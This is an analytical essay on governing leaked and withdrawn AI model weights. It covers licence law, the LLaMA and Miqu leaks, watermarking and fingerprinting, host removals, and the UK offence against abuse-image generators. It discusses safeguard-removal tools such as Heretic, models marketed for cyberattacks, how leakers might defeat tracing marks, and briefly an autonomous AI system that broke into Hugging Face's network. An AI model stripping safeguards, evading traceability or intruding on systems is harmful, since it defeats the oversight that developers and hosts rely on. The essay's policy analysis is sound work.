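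There is a reasonable case that weights can be copyrighted. Meta's engineers chose the training data, the design of the model and the training settings, and US law requires only a little creativity. Photographs have copyrights even though photographers don't choose the colour of each pixel. But a photographer usually has some idea of the picture and arranges things to get it. An engineer who includes Wikipedia in the training data doesn't know how this will affect any particular weight, so although the choice may be creative, it is hard to find that creativity in the weights.

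In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture and named a machine as its only author. The ruling makes it harder to claim copyright in something produced automatically, without a human author. But the case wasn't about weights, and the court didn't decide how much human direction would be enough, so a developer that names its engineers as authors could still argue that its case is different.

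If a court did recognise copyright in weights, takedown notices would have a firmer legal basis, and developers could sue people who ignored them. Developers could also use the copyright against competitors and against researchers who publish something embarrassing about a model. Henderson and Lemley give these risks as reasons for leaving many restrictions on AI models unenforceable, though they admit that companies would then have fewer ways to prevent misuse. They would rather have legislators decide which uses are harmful and ban those.

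### What contracts and trade secrets add

A licence has force because it permits something copyright would otherwise forbid. In a 2024 draft of their article, Henderson and Lemley pointed out that without copyright in the weights, a traditional open-source licence becomes "relatively meaningless". The developer could still argue that the terms are a contract, but a contract would bind only people who had dealt with the developer, and courts in some places won't enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect.

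For LLaMA, this meant that Meta could have sued whichever approved applicant broke the terms by leaking the files, but people who found the torrent on 4chan had not agreed to any terms with Meta.

Later Llama models were free to download under a licence, so many more people agreed to terms. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' legal terms, reports that under the Llama 3 licence Meta can end the agreement for any breach, and the user must then delete the model immediately. This formally lets Meta recall the model, but Meta can't verify the deletion, and someone who got the files from a third party can argue that they never accepted the clause. The licence also recognises users as the owners of the derivatives they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. Since a fine-tuned model is mostly the original weights with small changes, each side can claim to own most of the same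 file, and if copyright doesn't cover weights, possibly neither side owns it.

Trade-secret law protects information whether or not it has a creative author, as long as the information is valuable because others don't know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can use it against the person who stole or leaked the weights, or against someone who acquired them knowing that they were stolen. If the thief passes the files to a single rival company, trade-secret law may give the developer its best claim.

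Trade secret law works much less well after a public leak, because the information stops being secret. In 2004 a California appeals court reversed an order, obtained by an industry group, that forbade Andrew Bunner to post DeCSS, a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The court ruled this way in part because DeCSS had spread so widely that it had probably lost its protection. The judges accepted that a secret might survive an obscure or brief posting, so fast takedowns could have some legal value in the first hours of a leak, before the files spread. By the time Meta wrote to GitHub, LLaMA had been on a public torrent for more than two weeks.

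Companies have rarely tested any of this. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use. They think there were perfect test cases, such as Stable Diffusion, whose terms would prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent. Many users did so, yet nobody with an interest in the licence sued them. Henderson and Lemley suspect that these companies, which can afford lawyers, doubt the strength of their case. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images. That lawsuit was about what the defendants did with the weights, so it didn't depend on who owned them.

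### ChatBIT

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They had fine-tuned it for military questions and meant it to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, and the company said in response that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy.

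Meta could do little else. It could have terminated the licence, but researchers at a military academy in Beijing would have had no reason to delete anything, and an American judgment against them would have been nearly worthless.

It is less clear how much the breach mattered. The researchers reportedly used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a very small amount, and Meta dismissed the model as outdated. Chinese developers also had capable models of their own by then. ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence doesn't stop a foreign military from using a model, but it provides little evidence of how much a foreign military gains from one particular American model.

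### The Heretic notice of 2026

Licences and legal letters have more effect on people who have something to lose. In May 2026 the Heretic project, which makes a free tool for removing safeguards from open-weight models, announced that it had received a legal notice from Meta. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's statement, reports that a service provider emailed the notice on Meta's behalf. In response, the project removed all its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled.

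AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* summarises the same statement, including its sarcasm. The project remarked that 168 models from 23 competitors ranked above Llama on a public leaderboard, and that Meta was facing lawsuits over how it had made its own models. Neither summary gives the notice's legal basis. A contract claim would at least be more plausible here than against the people who downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights in 2023, because Meta published the later models under a licence.

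Meta got the removals it asked for without a lawsuit, and apparently without anyone settling whether it owned the weights. But the project could delete only the models in its own repositories, which were a small part of what people had made with the tool. PulseAugur's *Heretic tool removes Llama 3.3 guardrails, sees 13M downloads*, which summarises a Financial Times report, counts more than 3,500 models made with the tool and 13 million downloads of them.

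The tool also stayed available. After the notice, the project opened an official mirror on Codeberg, a code-hosting site in Germany, and announced plans for more. It was also working on technical ways to keep its models accessible without depending on one provider. Meta's notice had brought quick compliance, but it also gave the project a reason to host later files where a takedown notice would have less effect.

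## The Mistral leak of January 2024

When one of Mistral AI's private models leaked in January 2024, the French company did not publicly demand the files' removal, whereas Meta had sent takedown notices over LLaMA. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak, jokingly suggested an edit to the page offering the files, and mentioned that the model was watermarked. Some watermarks can identify which customer's copy leaked, information a developer can act on even when it can't recover the files.

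### A mystery model on Hugging Face

VentureBeat reported that a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on or about 28 January, and that an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The history of the model's page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, begins on 26 January. In the few lines on the page, miqudev called the model the "First model in the potential series" and told users to format their prompts as for Mistral's models, but didn't say who had trained it.

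miqudev posted three files, quantised to roughly 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight, but no 16-bit original. The largest file was 48.8 GB.

People started testing the files almost at once. According to Hugging Face's *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, by the early hours of 29 January one tester had benchmarked the smallest file and recorded it as "Mistral_Medium", the name of a hosted model that Mistral sold access to. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Other users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, a reasonable guess because the company had released Mixtral as a torrent.

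The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu-1-70b matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most of the tests users ran, and that in one it beat every model except GPT-4. That test was apparently EQ-Bench, which measures how well a model judges the feelings of characters in a dialogue. Smol AI, a newsletter that summarises AI discussion groups, reported EQ-Bench scores of 83.5 and 84.5. A user quoted by Second State said the model scored just below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and about 61% on what appears to be HumanEval, a programming test.

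In *added NOMERGE license*, another user, 152334H, measured scores of 74.0% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) and 70.4% on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). Volunteers ran most of these tests in a hurry on quantised or converted copies, so small differences between models mean little. The results are also dated. Hugging Face adopted a harder set of tests later in 2024, and the same copy scored 10.8% on the hardest level of its competition mathematics problems.

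### Mensch's explanation

Mensch confirmed the leak in a post dated 31 January, which TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had "distributed quite openly".

He also said that Mistral had made the model by further training Meta's published Llama 2 weights, instead of starting from scratch, because it wanted to begin working with a few customers quickly. Mistral started this training as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster and finished on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The leaked model was therefore about four months old.

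Smol AI reported that Mistral had confirmed miqu-1-70b as an early version of Mistral Medium. That goes further than Mensch's post, which called it an old model and didn't mention Mistral Medium. The similar scores make the connection plausible.

Mensch didn't explain how he knew who was responsible. The watermark may have identified the customer, but Mistral had given the model to only a few customers, so it might have found the source just by asking them.

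### What users did with the files

The quantised files were fine for running the model, but the usual tools for training and merging are designed for 16-bit weights, so 152334H converted the 5-bit file back to 16 bits. This doesn't recover the precision lost in quantisation, because the software only writes each rounded number in a longer format. If a weight of 0.4321 had become 0.43, the converted file would still hold 0.43. At two bytes for each of 69 billion weights, the converted file takes up about 138 GB, nearly three times as much as the 5-bit file.

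152334H compared the two versions by asking each for "eloquent high camp prose about a cute catgirl". The first 22 words of the answers matched. 152334H's copy was close enough for other people to build on, and by April 2025 Hugging Face listed 25 fine-tuned models, 50 merges and 14 new quantisations based on it.

In one of the stranger merges, described in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram turned the 70-billion-parameter model into a 103-billion-parameter one by repeating some of its 80 layers. wolfram stacked three overlapping blocks of 40 layers, covering the first half, the middle and the second half, which gave 120 layers without any new training. A separate project, Senku-70B, fine-tuned the converted copy and reported a slightly higher EQ-Bench score of 84.89. On Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* page, its maker waived all rights to the changes and offered them separately, much as LMSYS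 had published Vicuna as differences from LLaMA.

These people wrote licences for the weights despite having no clear right to them. 152334H allowed almost any use of the converted model but prohibited merging it with other models without the licence holder's permission. The model's page lists 50 merges. wolfram credited Mistral, joked that nobody should use a model containing leaked weights, and then argued that nobody owns weights produced by a machine.

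Companies also offered the model. Featherless, which sells access to open-weight models, still listed 152334H's conversion, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, in 2026. It also listed Midnight-Miqu, a merge intended for role-play and storytelling.

The original page stayed online as well. In April 2025 it still had all three files and 985 likes, and Hugging Face showed 712 downloads. A copy of miqudev's page on a mirror site suggests the original was still up in May 2026, more than two years after Mensch publicly confirmed the leak.

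### Why Mistral may have left the page up

Mensch responded on Hugging Face with a proposed edit to the page, titled "Might consider attribution", which VentureBeat mistakenly described as a comment. The edited text, preserved on Hugging Face's *miqu 70b* page, has the words "Leaked from" above a huge M drawn in block characters, apparently Mistral's logo. The leaker, miqudev, accepted the change, so the page then credited the company.

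Mensch gave no reason for leaving the files up. The simplest inference is that he did so because the model was old. He stressed its age and said Mistral had made good progress since, and a company loses less from the leak of a model it has already surpassed.

Removing the model also looked futile. In a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked Hugging Face to take it down. In response, another promised to share it by torrent, and a third promised to upload it again. Someone else urged Hugging Face to ask Mistral before deleting anything, since the company did not seem to care. In another report titled *Ethical issue(s)*, on 152334H's page, BarraHome wrote that the model was stolen and closed the report the same day.

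Mistral had little legal recourse. To send a US takedown notice, it would have had to claim copyright in weights it had built on Meta's, and it's doubtful that anyone can own such a copyright. Mensch had also said that Mistral distributed the model "quite openly", which would weaken a claim that the model was a trade secret.

Mistral may have cared about its reputation too. Many of the people downloading miqu-1-70b were its customers or admirers, and they were comparing one of its old models with GPT-4. A legal threat would have spoiled that good publicity. By 2026 the company was publishing weights from its Medium line itself, including *Mistral Medium 3.5*, but this is weak evidence of its reasons two years earlier.

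The model's age and the futility of trying to remove it seem enough to explain Mistral's decision. The company might have acted very differently if the customer had leaked its newest model.

Leaving the page up didn't make the model legal to use. Users asked miqudev for a licence, and one pointed out that without one the model was "proprietary by default". Another asked Mensch to release the model officially, arguing that volunteers couldn't afford to train a competitive one themselves. A cautious company would probably have avoided miqu-1-70b, but hobbyists kept using it.

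### How a mark can identify the leaker

A developer can trace leaks by giving every customer a slightly different copy of the weights and recording who received which version. If a copy appears online, the developer can use those differences to identify the customer. Meta apparently hadn't done this with LLaMA and had only the leaker's download link as evidence.

Seven months after the LLaMA leak, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published a method for marking such models. The method, described in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), works because many parts of a language model have no natural order. A developer can shuffle the thousands of units in a layer without changing the model's output, as long as they shuffle the connections to neighbouring layers to match.

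The order can then serve as a serial number. Fernandez and colleagues allowed 256 possible shuffles at each marked place, enough to store one byte. With two places in each of the 32 layers of the smallest LLaMA model, the mark was

32 × 2 = 64 bytes

long, far more than a developer needs to number its customers. Adding it took 3.5 seconds, and 37 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model. To read the mark, the developer compares the leaked weights with the original under each of the 256 shuffles and picks the closest match, place by place.

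The mark only has to match closely, so moderate changes to the weights do it little harm. The team recovered every byte after fine-tuning, though they tested this on only one model. A full check also recovered every byte after quantisation to 3 bits. They acknowledged that a hostile recipient who knows the method can defeat the mark. In that case, the developer could recognise the model as an unauthorised copy but would not know whose copy it was.

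Reading such a mark requires the leaked files. If someone runs a leaked model behind a website, the developer can only send it questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore trained a model to give particular unusual answers to secret questions, and proposed different questions for each recipient. They chose each answer at random from three plausible but uncommon words, so an unrelated model should give the expected answer at most a third of the time. If the answers are independent, the chance that it gets ten out of ten is at most

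(1/3)^10 ≈ 0.00002

or about 1 in 59,000. The developer may have to reveal these questions to prove its case, and whoever runs a stolen copy can then filter them out. This is why Nasery and colleagues wanted a large supply. They fitted 24,576 questions into one 8-billion-parameter model without noticeably harming its performance.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, cited both the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as reasons to mark each customer's copy. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word. They trained a small set of add-ons once and merged a different combination into each copy. Their standard code had 16 positions with four options each, so 64 add-ons could produce 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. They identified the copies in tests with up to 10,000 licensees,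 and the marks generally survived quantisation and fine-tuning. The team was testing its own method, however, and a real leaker might try an attack it didn't test.

### How well marks survive later changes

Some fingerprinting methods survive modification much better than others. *DNF* (2026) compares two earlier kinds of fingerprint and reports that, after further training, the success rate of one fell to 0% while the other's stayed at 100%. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning, and the fingerprints still worked after quantisation. A developer has to choose a method before it knows how people will modify a leaked copy, and people modified miqu-1-70b in many different ways.

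Some watermarks instead leave a statistical pattern in the text a model writes, so that people can recognise the text as machine-made. If every customer's copy produces the same pattern, the pattern can't reveal who leaked the model. Mensch didn't specify which kind of watermark Mistral had used.

Text watermarks have survived changes to the weights less well. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the existing methods against ordinary modifications and found none that was truly durable. With *MarkTune* (2025), a newer method, detection fell from 96% to 75% after 8-bit quantisation and to 58% after merging. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) simulated merges while training the watermark into the model, which raised detection by 25 percentage points on average with one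 common merging method.

### Why tracing deters leaks but recalls nothing

An early-access customer has a contract with the developer, a business relationship to protect and an employee it can discipline. This makes the threat of being traced more serious for the customer than a takedown notice is for an anonymous user on 4chan. In the earlier example with 1,000 recipients, the chance of at least one leak was 63%. If marking the copies cuts each recipient's chance from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, the overall chance becomes

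1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.10

The tenfold reduction is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured how much marks deter people. Marks deter only recipients who know about them and expect consequences. Mistral's leaker either didn't know about the watermark or wasn't deterred by it, and Mensch did not publicly name the employee or the customer.

A mark also identifies a copy, not the person who leaked it. If hackers steal the weights from a customer, the mark points to that customer, so the developer would need other evidence before blaming anyone. Preventing such thefts is the role of security rules.

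Tracing a leak doesn't recover the files. Even if Mistral had identified the employee on the first day and the employee had deleted their own copies, 152334H would still have had one, as would everyone who had downloaded the model or merged it into another. When a developer publishes weights openly, all users normally download the same files, so there is no individual mark to trace.

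## Models removed by their publishers or by hosting sites

The people who uploaded Meta's and Mistral's leaked files wanted them to stay online. Removal should be easier when a publisher withdraws its own model or a hosting site bans it, because nobody has to send a takedown notice or argue about copyright. Several such removals have happened since 2024, but none removed every copy, and the files usually reappeared on another page or site. This can still reduce use if the new copies are harder to find, but there is hardly any data on whether it did.

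### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, China-based researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, an open-weight language model, and Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* dates the announcement to Monday (15 April), but a report by the news site The Information, which appears in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, dates it to Tuesday.

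The team apologised on 16 April. In a post that Android Authority reproduced, it explained that it hadn't released a model for months, didn't know the new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. According to the report on Slashdot, Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, and the board tests whether a model will produce harmful output such as violent or disturbing content. So Microsoft seems to have withdrawn WizardLM-2 because nobody had checked it, not because anyone had found a problem. The team said it was completing the test quickly, and presumably expected to put the model back.

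404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model during those few hours and uploaded it again to the same two sites. It concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for its customers, also hosted WizardLM-2. After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI kept offering it, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", and ran its own toxicity test. This was probably the easiest copy for Microsoft to act against, since a known company hosted it.

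Recalling every copy of WizardLM-2 would have changed little, because the researchers had made it by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral, and Mistral released its own fine-tuned version that same week. Removing the official pages may have deterred people who would download a model from Microsoft but not from a stranger. There are no download figures from before or after the deletion, so the number of people deterred is unknown.

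### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, made the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, after nearly two years.

Stability AI had itself once tried to get the model taken down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request. According to Hugging Face's *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face closed the matter when Stability's lawyers withdrew the demand.

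In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported on images of child sexual abuse in LAION, a dataset used to train image generators. The report called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". When LAION released a cleaned-up dataset in August 2024, Thiel praised it but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

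Runway removed the model that same week, calling the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised another possible reason in its headline. Both reasons could apply, since companies do retire old models and Runway had reason to distance itself from this one.

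The model remained easy to get. Another Hugging Face account posted a replacement and last updated it on 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway removed the original. By November 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community* page showed 2.36 million downloads of the replacement, a count that excludes older downloads. Programs probably made many of these downloads automatically, so the number of people who downloaded it is likely to be much smaller. In September 2025, the hosting company DeepInfra was also offering the model online, and its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page described it as the most widely used version of Stable Diffusion.

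The 2.36 million downloads can't be compared with an earlier figure because Runway's original page, as preserved in elit333's *Delete v1-5-pruned.ckpt* (2023), showed 10,700 likes but no download count. The removal caused some inconvenience. In July 2025 the user aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the original page returned an error, and someone replied with the address of a repository that had the same content.

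If Runway only wanted to stop maintaining an old model, it succeeded. The removal did very little to keep the model from people making abuse images, because the replacement was on the same site under nearly the same name. Hugging Face could have deleted the replacement too, but a publisher that retires a model isn't asking the host to ban it, and Runway's stated reason gave Hugging Face no grounds to treat other people's copies as forbidden.

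### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced that it would no longer allow models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. Most of these are small add-on files that adapt a general image generator to one person, and many users made pornography with them without that person's consent. Civitai acted under pressure from the payment processors it depended on, which had no control over the files but did not want to be associated with such material.

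The site gave uploaders a short period before the deletions, and some users made copies in that time. They organised on the chat service Discord, and by July the group had hundreds of members who were finding deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 models deleted by Civitai were on Hugging Face. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, helped with the count. They had collected data from Civitai and found that it had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Their spreadsheet listed each model's name, old address and digital fingerprint. A reporter looked up the deleted models on a search site built by the archivists to see which were on Hugging Face.

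Taken at face value, these numbers mean that about one deleted model in ten had reappeared there within about two months. Both are minimum figures, and the count covers only one host, so the true share could be quite different. People also tend to save the models they most want, so the re-uploaded tenth could account for far more than a tenth of the use. Still, most of the 50,000 may have become much harder to get, in which case the ban reduced access more than the number of re-uploads suggests.

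The archivists gave the copies they moved to Hugging Face generic names, and nothing on the pages showed whom the models depicted, so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. This also made the copies harder for moderators to identify, but a host could still recognise unaltered ones using the fingerprints in the Zurich spreadsheet.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study, analysed the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of image models on the same two sites. Of the deepfake models it identified, 96% targeted women, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the study. Many were openly meant for making intimate images without consent, although the sites' terms forbade this.

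Hugging Face's rules were somewhat less clear about models of real people. They prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, the company wrote that it also wanted to address consent in how people's identities are represented. But 404 Media found no explicit ban on models that imitate real people, and such models also have nonsexual uses. For example, two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might use them to mock him.

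More than a week after that report, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models labeled in their file names as tools for making pornographic images of female celebrities. One, designed to produce a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been up for almost five months. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, replied that the company was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited people to report it.

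Transformer then sent Hugging Face a list of addresses. By 24 July the company had removed some but not all of the listed models, and it had not banned the most prolific uploaders. This is a bit surprising, because a few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the collection. Banning them would have taken much less work than finding thousands of disguised files, even if some uploaders had returned under new names.

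A year later the site still hosted many tools of this kind. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, reported that Hugging Face had deleted the model of the teenage-looking actress. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still appeared to have their accounts, though some or all of their content was gone. Another user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Hugging Face did not respond to a request for comment before publication.

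Nobody seems to have published download figures for the same models before and after Civitai's ban. Such figures would have to cover every site to measure the ban's effect on total downloads. Suppose people download a model 1,000 times a month, all from one site. If that site deletes it and copies elsewhere then get 600 downloads a month, the site's figures would show a fall of 100%, but total downloads would have fallen by only 40%.

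Hosts' decisions may still matter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traced a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online to a small number of models, whose variants spread largely through a few platforms, including Civitai. If most users depend on a few sites, a ban enforced by all of them could have a large effect. Civitai's ban had a gap because Hugging Face did not enforce an equivalent one.

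### Tools that run on the host's own site

Hugging Face also has a feature called Spaces, which lets people use hosted models in a web browser without downloading anything. Deleting a Space cuts off everyone who used the model there.

For its report *Unmoderated by Design*, the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces in the summer of 2026. Seven of them undressed a clothed woman in a picture on request. The researchers also set up their own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, and recorded what visitors asked for. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

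In a separate review of almost 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking their output. Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers used, but said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Senator Margaret Hassan challenged this in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), asking whether the company had ever tried and how many tools it had removed. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

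Even if Hugging Face is right about filtering, it could still delete individual tools that fail a simple test. AI Forensics found seven of them with one prompt. The failure had much more to do with how little moderation the company was doing than with the nature of open weights.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Hugging Face hosts a quickly growing number of language models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted more than 6,000 of one common type in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July more than 6,500 models on the site had one of three tags showing that someone had removed their safeguards. The two counts cover different sets of tags, so the difference between them doesn't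 measure growth from May to July.

Hugging Face's written rules ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they post. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", and the company can delete content or suspend accounts.

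In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same account still offered several other models with their restrictions removed, including one updated in the previous few days. Other accounts also advertised models for attacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

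That removal seems almost useless as a barrier, since anyone who wanted the deleted model could find a close substitute from the same uploader. It may have discouraged people from advertising so bluntly. No download figures are available for the model before its removal or for its substitutes afterwards, so it is unclear whether anyone gave up.

The rule is hard to enforce partly because it depends on what a model is designed for. A model that answers every question will answer questions about breaking into computers, but its maker can truthfully say that it wasn't built for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. If the rule is interpreted this way, most of the 6,500 models could comply, and Hugging Face would mainly be checking how models are described.

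The case for stricter removal has strengthened as open-weight models have improved. In September 2026, Anthropic found that one such model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. Anthropic competes with open models, but its results are specific and other laboratories can check them. By these results, the model is a far more capable tool for attackers than LLaMA was in 2023.

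Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made what seems to be the best argument for removal by the host. He accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. Taking the model down could stop people who would use it but couldn't make one themselves.

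Defenders use these models as well, and Woodward agreed that unrestricted ones help security professionals investigate weaknesses. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's network. The company first tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, according to *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a post on its site. Boudier advised security teams to have an open model ready on their own machines. This supports access to open weights in general, but it is weaker support for letting anyone download a model advertised for writing ransomware.

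*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) quotes Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who thought the benefits did not outweigh the risks. It also quotes Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models come to refuse requests. Arditi wanted users to be able to customise a model without removing nearly all of its restrictions. Hugging Face could encourage this with its rules, but someone would first have to work out how much customisation to allow.

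Hugging Face acts much faster when a file is built to harm the person who downloads it. In November 2026 the security firm JFrog found an account posting fake models that stole passwords and other credentials, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hidden malware is easier to judge than a model's purpose because a file either contains a harmful program or doesn't, and no honest user wants one.

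That same month, a researcher called Root0ne scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that carried malware. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. One copy was still available from another host, Ollama.

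## Laws against possessing or downloading a model

Deleting a model from a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A law can make it a crime to possess those copies, and like laws against possessing illegal weapons, it can do some good even if nobody finds every copy. In 2026 Britain passed such a law against AI models made to generate child sexual abuse images. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who had written to Meta about LLaMA, proposed a far broader ban on Chinese AI in 2025, but Congress has not acted on it.

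### What the British offence covers

The British government announced the offence in February 2025. Jacques (2025) reported in *New laws to crack down on AI-generated child sex abuse materials* that it would apply to models "optimised" to create such images and that Britain would be the first country with this kind of law. The offence went into the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April 2026.

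The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation, as well as possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence covers a full set of weights, a small add-on file and a website that runs the model. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

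The offence applies throughout the United Kingdom, but the images it covers vary. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, they include drawings and cartoons as well as realistic pictures, while in Scotland they include only photographs and images that look like photographs. A model that produces only cartoons could therefore be legal to possess in Scotland but illegal in the rest of the country.

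The Act uses "made or adapted for use" instead of the earlier word "optimised". Under either wording, a general image generator shouldn't be covered merely because someone could misuse it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably still legal to own, despite its popularity for making explicit images. Someone who fine-tunes it on abuse images has clearly adapted it.

Some cases in between are harder. US prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and used carefully chosen prompts to produce sexual images of children. Because people also use such components to make legal pornography, a British prosecutor would have to argue that the whole set-up was adapted for abuse images, perhaps by pointing to the prompts.

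### Knowledge, defences and current status

The definition of the offence doesn't mention intent or knowledge, but a person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. A person charged with possession also has a defence if they prove that someone sent them the file unasked and that they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence is available to someone accused of making or adapting a generator, although a court might well read "for use" as requiring proof of purpose.

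A person accused of the generator offence apparently has to prove their defence, because the Act doesn't say otherwise. It does for a different offence, deterring someone from reporting child abuse. There, the accused only has to raise enough evidence for a defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Police and others working to prevent or investigate crime have a defence, as do the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Act contains no general defence for academics or journalists. By contrast, a person in Scotland charged under the same Act with possessing written advice on making abuse images can plead a "legitimate reason".

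Companies that only carry data are exempt. A host is also exempt, but only if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. Any company within reach of British courts therefore has a strong reason to delete such a file. Unlike Meta's takedown notices, the law doesn't depend on anyone owning a copyright in the weights.

None of this was in force by late August 2026. Most of the Act takes effect only when ministers make regulations to start it, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, noted that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. The official text saved on 25 August still marked the generator offence as not yet in force, and there is no sign of a prosecution under it so far.

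### Authorised testing

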